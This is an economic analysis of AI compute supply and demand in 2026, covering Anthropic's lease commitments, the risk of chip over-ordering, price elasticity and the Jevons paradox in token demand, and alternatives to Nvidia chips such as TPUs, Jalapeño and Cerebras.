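SpaceX has become one of Anthropic's main suppliers as well as a rival. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in the Colossus and Colossus II data centres, according to SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Payments were lower in May and June, while SpaceX was still bringing the chips into service. Forlini reports that further agreements up to October raised the maximum to $120.5 billion through 2029.

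Cape Fear Advisors calculated that full delivery would cost $3.1 billion a month. At that rate, $120.5 billion would pay for about 39 months, so reaching the maximum would require the agreements to last almost to the end of 2029. But either company can end them on 90 days' notice, and if Anthropic did so, its minimum obligation after giving notice would be only about $9 billion at the full rate.

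This lets Anthropic leave if its sales disappoint, but it also lets SpaceX reclaim the chips. SpaceX would have most reason to do so when chips are scarce, and Anthropic would then struggle to replace them. If chips are plentiful, Anthropic has most reason to leave, and SpaceX would struggle to find another tenant of that size.

Anthropic also warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first, or learn about its business from how much compute it uses. To depend on them less, Anthropic has started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide the buildings and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic expects this capacity to replace expensive short-term compute, but the leases also add to what it must pay even if customers leave.

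### How shortages lead to over-ordering

A shortage can make demand look larger than it is. Suppose ten companies each need 100 chips and the supplier can make only 500. If the supplier fills half of each order, every company has a reason to order 200 in the hope of receiving 100. Orders then total 2,000 chips, although the companies need only 1,000. If the supplier expands to make 2,000, it will have twice the capacity its customers need. Once customers see deliveries arriving on time, they cancel their extra orders and use up any spare stock before ordering again.

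Cisco, which makes equipment for computer networks, went through such a cycle in 2000 and 2001. Internet and telephone companies were building networks quickly and parts were short, so customers placed larger or duplicate orders to secure deliveries. Cisco in turn committed to buying parts well in advance. When investors stopped financing many of the new telecoms companies, Cisco's sales fell by about 30% in a single quarter, and it wrote off about $2.2 billion of excess inventory. Cisco had also lent money to some of its customers, and it lost some of those loans as well as the customers' orders.

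AI companies have similar financial ties with their suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply it and buy from it. Forlini also lists potential infrastructure financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. These arrangements let Anthropic secure capacity sooner. But if its growth stalled, its suppliers could lose a customer, a return on their investment and the repayment of financing at the same time.

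Chip sales can fall even if nobody orders more than they need, because most purchases are made to expand computing capacity. If an industry has 100 units of compute and wants 250 a year later, it buys 150. If it wants 375 the year after that, it buys 125. In that second year its compute grows by 50%, but its purchases fall by 17%. In late November SemiAnalysis forecast a larger drop, with spending on AI chips falling 28% in 2028 to $758 billion, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026). That implies spending of about $1.05 trillion in 2027. The world's stock of compute could keep growing quickly after such a fall, but suppliers that had built factories for a trillion-dollar market would have too much capacity.

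When Cisco's sales slumped, telecoms companies could cancel many of their equipment orders, whereas AI labs have signed take-or-pay contracts. The deposits and guarantees that SK Hynix requires also make duplicate orders expensive. Over-ordering would therefore show up first as tenants subletting chips or leaving them idle, and later as lower sales for Nvidia and TSMC. Long contracts may delay the correction, but someone would still have to pay for the unused capacity.

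The large cloud companies are also much stronger financially than the telecoms start-ups of 2000, because they earn profits from other businesses. They can keep buying chips through a weak year, though their shareholders may not want them to.

Idle AI chips also lose their value much faster than optical fibre. Much of the fibre that companies laid around 2000 went unused for years but was still good when traffic caught up. A surplus of chips would therefore cost owners more, but it should also be shorter, because buyers will replace old chips sooner.

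### Has a surplus begun?

By late November there was some evidence of excess supply. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". SpaceX had cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters by up to about 35%, and Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its lease on about 50,000 H200s, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Parekh called SpaceX the first warning sign for the chip-rental market and noted that US restrictions on China were freeing capacity just as other chips became available to rent.

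The returned H200s are weak evidence of a surplus. They would have made up only about 4% of the compute that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and its fleet has grown since. Anthropic had also said it wanted to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, so it could give up old chips while using more compute overall. According to EconoTimes, the implied rent for an H200 rose 14.7% in the week to November 28. Although one week's prices prove little, a rise would be unexpected if the returned H200s were hard to rent out.

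SpaceX's price cuts are stronger evidence of a surplus, because a company with customers waiting for its chips has no reason to offer a third off. However, the cuts applied only to small clusters, and Musk says prices for large ones are still rising. A few weak months may also not last. Crosley wrote in December 2025 that supply was catching up with demand, but the spring shortage began a few months later.

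The evidence is consistent with a current shortage of large clusters for immediate use, and with buyers and sellers expecting more supply in 2027. Whether that supply becomes a surplus depends mainly on customers' spending. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing by 25% or more a quarter, it can use and pay for the capacity it has ordered for the next year. If growth falls to 10% a quarter, its revenue over that year would be about $87 billion, and its $69.8 billion of commitments would take 80% of it. Anthropic would then have strong reasons to end flexible leases and sublet chips, and there would be downward pressure on rents across the market.

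The present shortage is a shortage at current prices, so a buyer who pays more can still get more compute. Anthropic found $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in a single quarter by paying more, but a start-up without that money might find nothing it could afford. For the world as a whole, though, higher rents only move this month's chips to the users who will pay most, leaving less for the others.

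## Will cost-conscious buyers use less computing power?

Many companies cut what they paid for each AI task in 2026, but total use kept growing. Whether cheaper tasks lead to more or less computing depends on how strongly demand responds to price (the price elasticity of demand). Most estimates put this elasticity near or below one, at least in the short run, so efficiency alone would leave total compute about the same or reduce it. So far, more capable models have increased demand by more than cost-cutting has reduced it.

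### How buyers cut the cost of a task

The simplest way to save money is to use a smaller or open-weight model. A company can also install a router, software that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Providers charge less for repeated text they have already cached, and buyers can send less text. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) describes LLMLingua, a Microsoft Research tool that shortens prompts up to 20-fold. Microsoft says this lowers benchmark performance only slightly.

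A coding agent's request with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens illustrates the savings. According to TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing*, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, costs $0.10 and $0.50 for the same amounts. The caching row assumes that 80% of the input is already stored and that the provider bills that part at a tenth of the normal rate.

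| Method | Cost per request | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no economies | $0.30 | – |
| Fable 5 with caching | $0.12 | 60% |
| Fable 5 with input cut to 10,000 tokens | $0.15 | 50% |
| Half of requests routed to Haiku 5.5 | $0.15 on average | 50% |
| All requests sent to Haiku 5.5 | $0.003 | 99% |

The last row is a saving only if Haiku can do the work. If it fails and someone has to repeat the task on Fable, the buyer pays for both attempts.

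A buyer's bill can also fall by more than their use of compute, because prices include the seller's profit. Based on Epoch AI's guesses about profit margins, GPT-5.5 cost nearly four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6 but was priced 7.5 times as high. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Kimi K2.6 would cut the bill by 87% but the cost of computing by only about 73%.

Providers can also save by storing a model's parameters as less precise numbers, which take up less memory and move faster, or by pruning the model. In McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*, these two methods together cut the cost per token by 85% to 95%. Providers have already made some of that saving, since they often run models such as Kimi K2.6 with four-bit parameters.

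### What companies did in 2026

In the spring, some technology companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon ranked employees by their AI use, and Meta held an internal competition. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting use and Amazon had scrapped its ranking. Amazon had found employees using extra tokens to raise their rank, according to *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (张). Companies could therefore cut some of the spring's demand without losing useful work.

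Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool. Blake reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 in October. At the prices Epoch AI used in May, an engineer who switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Kimi K2.6 could use more than three times as many tokens for $200 as they had for $300.

Accenture reportedly began to pay centrally for only $29 of Claude use per person per month, when some employees had been spending up to $1,000. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) reports that the company denied this was a firm limit. Employees can charge further use to a project's budget with authorisation, so the policy should reduce casual use more than work that a client is paying for.

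AT&T has published the clearest saving. It cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56% by routing employees' requests to cheaper models, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). Blake puts the loss of quality at 2%. AT&T already sends 40% of its queries to open models and is aiming for 60% to 70%. If a company's open models cost 90% less than its closed ones, it would have to move about 62% of its work, measured by original cost, to save 56%.

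None of these companies has said how much computing it used afterwards. AT&T doesn't seem to expect to use less AI. It plans to keep employees' spending on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models flat in the coming years and use more open models, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the third quarter, after many of the caps had taken effect.

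Some companies think limits on AI spending are a mistake. Databricks, which sells data software, doesn't cap its engineers' AI budgets, 张 reports. Cohen (2026) argues in *Our AI agent experience* that a company can recover from overspending by the next quarter but can't recover from being left behind. Both sides of the debate include people with products to sell. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens, while Databricks and Microsoft offer tools for controlling AI costs.

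### From cheaper tasks to total compute

Suppose a better method reduces the compute needed for a task by a factor g, and the price falls by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is e, buyers will want g^e times as many tasks. Each task takes 1/g as much compute, so total compute changes by:

- g^e ÷ g = g^(e−1)

For a tenfold saving, this gives:

| Elasticity, e | Number of tasks | Total compute |
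|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | falls to about a third |
| 1 | 10 times as many | no change |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | about triples |

When e is above 1, using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. This is the Jevons paradox, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865. Total spending changes by the same factor, so if nothing else changes, a price cut raises buyers' bills only when e is above 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes that AI inference will meet this condition because lower prices open up new uses, but it does not measure whether this is true.

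A company with a fixed AI budget behaves as if e were 1. When more efficient models halve the price of a task, the company buys twice as many tasks and uses the same amount of compute. A spending cap therefore stops its bill from growing but doesn't reduce its compute use. If chips themselves become cheaper, the same budget buys more compute.

The formula assumes that providers pass on the whole saving. If a tenfold saving lowers the price only 3.2-fold, the number of tasks must still grow tenfold to keep total compute use level, which requires an elasticity of 2. Providers seldom lower the price of an existing model. On the OpenRouter marketplace, savings have mostly reached buyers through new models.

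New abilities can also increase demand at an unchanged price. If they multiply demand by S, total compute changes by:

- S × g^(e−1)

With a tenfold saving and e = 0.5, compute still rises if S is more than 3.2. Coding agents appear to have had a large effect of this kind. They call a model many times to finish one task, and companies' AI bills tripled as the agents spread, even though the price per token was falling, according to 张. Lower prices can't explain that whole increase, because engineers couldn't have bought the same service a few years earlier at any price.

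When chips are short, the formula describes the demand for compute but not how many chips are running. If one company needs fewer chips, another uses them, so the change affects rental prices rather than the number of chips in use. Economising would leave chips idle only if it reduced demand below the available capacity, even at prices just high enough to cover running costs.

### What the measured elasticities show

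The most careful estimate for language models comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They collected daily data on prices and tokens from OpenRouter. They looked at open-weight models, which several providers often run at different prices. Comparing cheap models with expensive ones would be misleading, because better models usually cost more and attract more users.

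Their first calculation adjusted for the date but not for differences between models, and gave an elasticity of 0.55. Adjusting for each model's quality raised it to 1.08. In the strictest version, they compared providers of the same model on the same day, adjusted for each provider's usual popularity with that model, and got 1.11, with an error range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. If that range applied to the whole market, a tenfold saving could do anything from halving total compute to multiplying it by 3.5.

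But the result applies to individual providers. Suppose two providers each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and gains 11 million tokens a day, all from the other. Its elasticity is about 1.1, but the market still uses 200 million tokens a day. OpenRouter's software also chooses providers partly by price, so some of the measured response came from an algorithm rather than people. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the whole market's short-run elasticity is much lower than 1.11, which counts against the Jevons paradox over that period.

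The response to a price cut could be larger over several years, because companies may need months to build products that use the cheaper model, and their customers need time to adopt them. Demirer and colleagues leave open whether the paradox holds over this longer period.

Their case studies offer a little evidence on whether new models add to total use or draw users from older models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seemed to add to total use without taking it from other models. But the case studies only compared use before and after each release, so a large new customer joining OpenRouter in the same weeks could have produced the same pattern.

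*State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2026), OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens, found almost no relation between price and use. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of price, because the models differ greatly in quality. GPT-5 Pro, for example, cost about 670 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, and was used about three times as much. Price alone explains little about which model people choose, but the correlation can't show how they would respond if all prices fell.

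In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) compared 261 model versions on the same marketplace, adjusting for benchmark scores. They estimated that demand for a typical version has a price elasticity of about 0.7. This is probably too low, because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss. If demand for a model had an elasticity below 1, its owner could raise the price, earn more and use fewer chips. So either buyers are more sensitive to price than estimated, or developers are keeping prices down to win customers.

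Older studies of cloud computing also offer some guidance. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013 and later estimates between about 0.5 and 0.94. Customers of a young service may have more uses for it that would become worthwhile at a lower price. If so, the 2013 figure is the better comparison for AI. But it is a single estimate, and all of these studies concern general-purpose computing.

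The last column below applies each figure to a tenfold saving, as if it described the whole market:

| Source | What buyers were choosing between | Elasticity | Total compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models | 0.05–0.07 | 0.11–0.12 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models, allowing for capability | about 0.7 | 0.5 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Providers of the same open model | 1.11 | 1.3 times |
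| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* | Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.6 times |
| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* | Cloud services, later studies | 0.5–0.94 | 0.3–0.9 times |

Growth over time can't settle the question either. Adjusted for capability and other features, prices on OpenRouter fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026, while the token counts for Google and for all providers grew about tenfold a year. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.9. But the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell by only 17% a year, which would imply an elasticity above 12. That is implausibly high, so most of the growth must have had other causes, such as better models, new products and first-time users.

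### Routine work and the best models

The difference between the 71% and 17% figures shows that buyers put most of the savings into better models instead of paying much less per token for the same quality. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another, measured across the models on sale, had about 15 times the other's share of use. At their estimated price elasticity, the weaker model would have to be about 50 times cheaper to match the stronger model's share. If buyers were twice as sensitive to price, it would still have to be about seven times cheaper.

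Capability matters more for some kinds of work than others. In programming, capability strongly affected which model people chose, and a leading model lost half its share of use within about nine weeks as newer ones arrived. In translation, a leading model's share hardly declined during its first year. Someone who already gets adequate translations has little reason to pay for a better model, while a coding agent that makes fewer mistakes can save an engineer hours.

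Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine optimisation, but $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, but closed models still processed most of the tokens. Buyers may value reliability or support that benchmarks don't measure.

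Sellers have adapted to this division. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. Models that reason at length cost over 30 times as much on average as those that don't. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model with a similar outcome, in which people with low-value tasks move to cheap open models, those with high-value tasks stay with premium ones, and the premium seller lowers prices for customers in between.

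A single average elasticity can therefore be misleading. Suppose half of all compute goes to routine work with an elasticity of 0.5 and half to demanding work with an elasticity of 1.5. After a tenfold saving, routine work would use about 0.16 of the original total and demanding work 1.58, so total compute would rise by 74%, whereas the average elasticity of 1 implies no change. Demanding work would then use about nine tenths of the compute. Demand for chips can rise despite widespread saving on simple tasks, as long as some other use responds strongly to lower costs.

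New uses can also appear suddenly, when the cost of a task drops below its value. McKinsey expects a tenfold fall in cost to take AI from a few valuable business uses into everyday work. For most business software, inference would have to become several times cheaper before sellers could make a lasting profit. If many uses are close to being worth their cost, demand could rise only a little after the next price cut and much more after the one that follows.

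### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which reduced its market value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that if developers could build and run good models with fewer chips, they would buy fewer chips. In the formula, they were assuming a large g and an elasticity well below 1.

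Some of the alarm came from misreading DeepSeek's estimate that it cost about $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which it based R1. The figure covered only the final training run, which is usually a small part of a developer's spending on compute.

Investors who expected cheaper models to reduce total purchases of chips were wrong, at least over the next two years. Chip rents fell during 2025, which seemed to support their view, but were rising again by spring 2026. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier.

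*Photons = Tokens* (2026) treats the episode as a case of the Jevons paradox and says demand exploded immediately, as cheaper tokens made uses such as bulk document processing affordable. The fall in rents in early 2025 doesn't fit that account. Zhang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's competitors hardly changed their prices in the eight weeks after the release. Only buyers who switched to DeepSeek or another cheap model paid less, and many of them didn't stay. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

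R1 lowered the price of tokens, but its publication also helped other developers build reasoning models, which use more tokens for each answer. Coding agents spread during the same period. Later chip sales therefore reflect both cheaper tokens and new ways to use them, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### Can budgets keep growing?

Sceptics doubt that businesses will keep paying more. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* that companies that used AI for everything saw their costs rise without a similar gain in productivity. An Uber executive also said that the gains were unclear compared with the expense. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The survey counts companies, not their spending, so the figure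 could stay flat even if the heaviest users gained a lot. But the other companies have little reason to increase their budgets.

Another objection, made in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026), is that prices may never be this low again because developers are subsidising tokens to attract customers. Anthropic's accounts don't support this if subsidising means selling tokens for less than the cost of the computing they use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned more than $5 for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers.

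There is better evidence that prices don't cover the cost of developing the models. Zhang and colleagues calculated that in 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue after paying for inference was less than the value their models lost as rivals released better ones. For OpenAI, this holds only if the cost of serving people who don't pay is included. If investors stopped covering the difference, developers would have to raise prices or spend less on research. Doubling every price would cut use by 38% if the elasticity is 0.7, and by just over half if it is 1.1.

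Spending also can't keep rising this fast indefinitely. If a company uses ten times as many tokens each year and the average price falls by 17%, its bill grows 8.3-fold. The businesses that use AI most already spend about $7,500 per employee each month, or $90,000 a year, according to figures from the payments company Ramp that Landymore cites. Another year of such growth would take them to about $750,000 per employee, more than most companies could justify. For token use to keep growing at that pace, companies that still spend little would have to use much more, or tokens would have to become much cheaper.

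Uber's limit of $18,000 a year for one tool gives a rough idea of how much further spending could grow. If all of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers spent that much, they would spend $540 billion a year, a little over five times the combined annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026. At 8.3-fold annual growth, spending would reach that level in under ten months. Other professions could add to the total, and companies could raise their limits if AI took over more of the work they now pay people to do. But if limits like Uber's became common and stayed in place, growth in computing for these customers would depend mainly on how fast the cost of running a chip fell.

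## Will buyers move to other kinds of chips, and does that ease the shortage?

Buyers can also cut the cost of each token by running models on chips cheaper than Nvidia's. Some large companies already do, and inference is easier to move than training. But most rival chips need the same advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which were all scarce in 2026, so switching tends to save the buyer money without adding much to the world's supply of chips. A few designs avoid one or more of these scarce inputs, but each suits a narrow range of work.

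### Why inference is easier to move

Training chips have to work in step, so the network between them matters as much as the chips themselves. Researchers also keep changing the model and the training method, so they need hardware that can run almost any program. A finished model is easier to move to an unfamiliar chip because it often fits on a single rack and may stay in service for months. A company can spend weeks tuning software for that one model and then use the result for trillions of tokens. Cost per token is also a simple way to compare suppliers.

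Developers with enough engineers can move training too. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 were trained and run mostly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

GPUs are still the safer choice for a company that doesn't know what it will need. SpaceX used the GPUs in its Colossus 1 data centre for training, then rented them to Anthropic, which used them to serve subscribers. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) gives this as an example of how flexible GPUs are.

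### How custom chips save money

Much of the saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's high-end chips sell for about $30,000 each at a margin of 75%, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (夏, 2026). If the 75% is a gross margin, each chip costs Nvidia about $7,500 to make. A supplier that made the same chip at the same cost could sell it for about $16,700 with a 55% margin.

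A custom design can also waste less time and energy. OpenAI's first inference chip, Jalapeño, stores each piece of the model in the memory nearest the circuits that will use it, so the data travels a shorter distance. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) claims 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as Nvidia's Blackwell systems.

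Shan, Xie and Nanos watched some of the tests reported in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) at OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers and the requests were short. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison. Jalapeño produced almost the same number of output tokens per dollar as Rubin did in early results. OpenAI hadn't yet added speculative decoding, which the Rubin tests used, so its chip may improve. OpenAI plans to begin using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the production to come late in 2027.

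### An independent comparison

Google's TPUs are further along. Google now sells them as well as renting them out, and Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood (TPUv7) chips. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 7, 2026) reported the first outside test of Ironwood on InferenceX, a benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. The test used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, and 8-bit numbers. Each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and each user received 100 tokens a second. The same chips handled prefill and decode, without speculative decoding.

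The cost per million tokens, counting input and output, follows from a chip's hourly cost and its speed:

- cost per million tokens = cost per chip-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

Ibarra and colleagues published the costs per million tokens. The speeds below are calculated from those costs and the hourly costs in SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*. Ironwood's hourly cost comes from a second comparison in the same test.

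| Chip | Cost per chip-hour | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second per gigabyte of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | $1.21 | 1,860 | $0.181 | 9.7 |
| Nvidia B200 | $1.73 | 2,160 | $0.222 | 11.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | $2.26 | 2,270 | $0.276 | 7.9 |

Ironwood was slower than the B200, but its hourly cost was 30% lower, so its tokens cost about 19% less. These are estimates of what a very large company pays to own and run the chips, not market rents. The two chips would cost the same per token if Ironwood's hourly cost rose by about 22%, to $1.48. Google could cut its price, since SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost at $1.03 an hour.

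When each user received only 20 tokens a second, Ironwood's advantage over the B200 grew to 50% more tokens per dollar. But users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200.

Nvidia stays ahead in other set-ups. Unlike Ironwood, its chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, though with some loss of quality. At medium response times, a GB300 rack that split prefill and decode between groups of chips delivered about 30% more output per dollar than Ironwood, even when Ironwood was priced at what it costs Google. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to close this gap as it improves the software it offers to outside customers. They hadn't yet tested Ironwood on long agent sessions.

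### A cheaper chip can use as much scarce memory

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* documents that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all draw on the same supplies of advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. If HBM limits production and every chip carries the same amount, each additional TPU means one fewer GPU can be made. Switching therefore eases the shortage only if the new chips do more computing with the same amount of the scarce parts.

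Ironwood and the B200 both have 192 gigabytes of HBM, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced 14% fewer tokens than the B200 with the same amount of memory, so moving this work from B200s to TPUs would slightly worsen a memory shortage while lowering the buyer's bill. At 20 tokens a second, Ironwood produced 5% more. The B300 produced the fewest tokens per gigabyte because it has 288 gigabytes, although the extra capacity is more useful for long requests than for the short ones in this test.

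Jalapeño also needs all three parts. Its processor is similar in size to one of Rubin's and is made with the same TSMC 3 nm process, but its peak speed is 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 17.5 quadrillion for the Rubin processor. A wafer of Jalapeño processors therefore provides about 23% less peak computing speed than a wafer of Rubin processors. OpenAI can make up the difference if its chips run closer to their peak than Rubin's do, which was one of its main aims in designing them.

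### Designs that avoid scarce parts

Some companies replace HBM with SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor itself. Cerebras makes a whole wafer into one chip, the WSE-3, which has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and needs neither HBM nor CoWoS. The chip can read that memory more than 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM, which largely removes the memory limit on decode.

Cerebras's wafer-sized chips can hold little data for their size. The 500 gigabytes of parameters in Kimi K2.6 would fill nearly all the SRAM on 12 wafers, leaving room for only about six key-value caches of 128,000 tokens each. Seven H100s could hold the same parameters, and a wafer yields about 60 processors of that size before losses, so Cerebras needs about 100 times as much wafer area to hold the model. Its chips are fast enough to generate many more tokens from each copy of the model, but they can serve only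 as many users at once as they have room to store caches for.

The design therefore makes most sense where people will pay for speed, such as in voice assistants or interactive coding. OpenAI has signed a three-year agreement with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, worth over $20 billion, according to TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (2026). That capacity is about 4% of the power that all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 would have drawn.

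Groq also builds chips around SRAM. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its core team, and it now pairs Groq chips with Rubin GPUs. Fierce Network's *Nvidia GTC* reports a 35-fold gain in throughput from the combination, but the figure comes from the product's launch, not an independent test.

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, goes further and builds a model's parameters permanently into the circuits. Its HC1 chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The chip uses TSMC's older 6 nm process and needs no HBM or CoWoS. Taalas claims a cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with 3.79 cents on a B200.

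Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. The leading models for programming lose much of their popularity in about the same time, so a chip made for one could be out of date soon after it arrived. These chips are better suited to translation, where the leading models stay popular for much longer.

Another approach uses separate chips for the two stages of inference, prefill and decode. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, so a prefill chip can do without HBM. SambaNova combines its own decode chips with Intel prefill GPUs that have no HBM. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) quotes a SambaNova executive who says that the company's air-cooled racks fit older buildings, while new GPU racks can need 120 to 250 kilowatts each and cooling equipment that takes 18 to 24 months to arrive. SambaNova sells the racks, so it has an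 interest in the claim, but if the claim holds, the racks could go into sites that can't support the newest GPUs.

Shan and colleagues explain that OpenAI chose a single chip for both prefill and decode because a fixed division between two kinds of chips is risky. If an operator buys 100 prefill chips and 100 decode chips, and better caching then halves the prefill work, 50 prefill chips sit idle even if users are waiting for decode. The mix of work has changed a lot as models have gone from short answers to long reasoning and then to agents.

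| Option | Advanced wafers | CoWoS | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest TPUs and Trainium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Yes, 3 nm | Yes | Yes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Yes, a whole 5 nm wafer per chip | No | No |
| Taalas HC1 | No, 6 nm | No | No |
| GPUs already in service | No new ones | No new packaging | No new memory |
| Phones and laptops | Yes, in many new models | No | No, but they need ordinary memory |

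### Old GPUs and small devices

Keeping old GPUs in service takes no new parts, and Epoch AI thinks many AI chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still running. While chips are scarce, old GPUs can rent for much more than their electricity costs. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 including its share of the power used by the data centre's other equipment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 14 cents an hour, while H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026.

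They do much less work than new chips, though. In the agent tests by Quilici and colleagues, the B300 delivered 12 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 on Qwen3.5. The H200, which has more memory than the H100, roughly matched the B200 per dollar on another model, but only with few simultaneous users. Part of the gap comes from a lack of software optimised for older chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* says that nobody had written the specialised software that GPUs of the H100's generation need to run Kimi K3, a much larger model, fast.

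Where power is scarcer than chips, an owner may do better to scrap old GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, the best GB300 set-up generates about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 set-up using 8-bit numbers. A GB300 draws about twice as much power, so the same electricity would produce eight or nine times as many tokens.

Reusing older chips can't relieve the shortage by much. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, chips more than two years old make up about 9% of it.

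Phones and laptops could take over some simple tasks. ABI Research expects companies to move some inference onto workstations and local sites to reduce costs and delays and keep data more secure. During decode, a device has to read the whole model for each token, so its speed is limited to:

- tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the model

A model with 8 billion parameters at half a byte each takes up 4 gigabytes. A phone that reads 60 gigabytes a second from memory could run it at no more than 15 tokens a second. That is fast enough to summarise a message, but slow for a model that reasons at length.

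Running models on devices that people already own adds capacity without new chips, but adding memory to new devices takes up factory capacity. Putting 4 more gigabytes in each of a billion phones would take 4 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory (DRAM), about as much as the total demand for HBM in 2026. HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte, so the phone memory would use about a third as much capacity as the HBM. Each phone's copy of the model would also serve only one person, while a copy in a data centre can serve hundreds at once.

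### Agents need ordinary processors and memory

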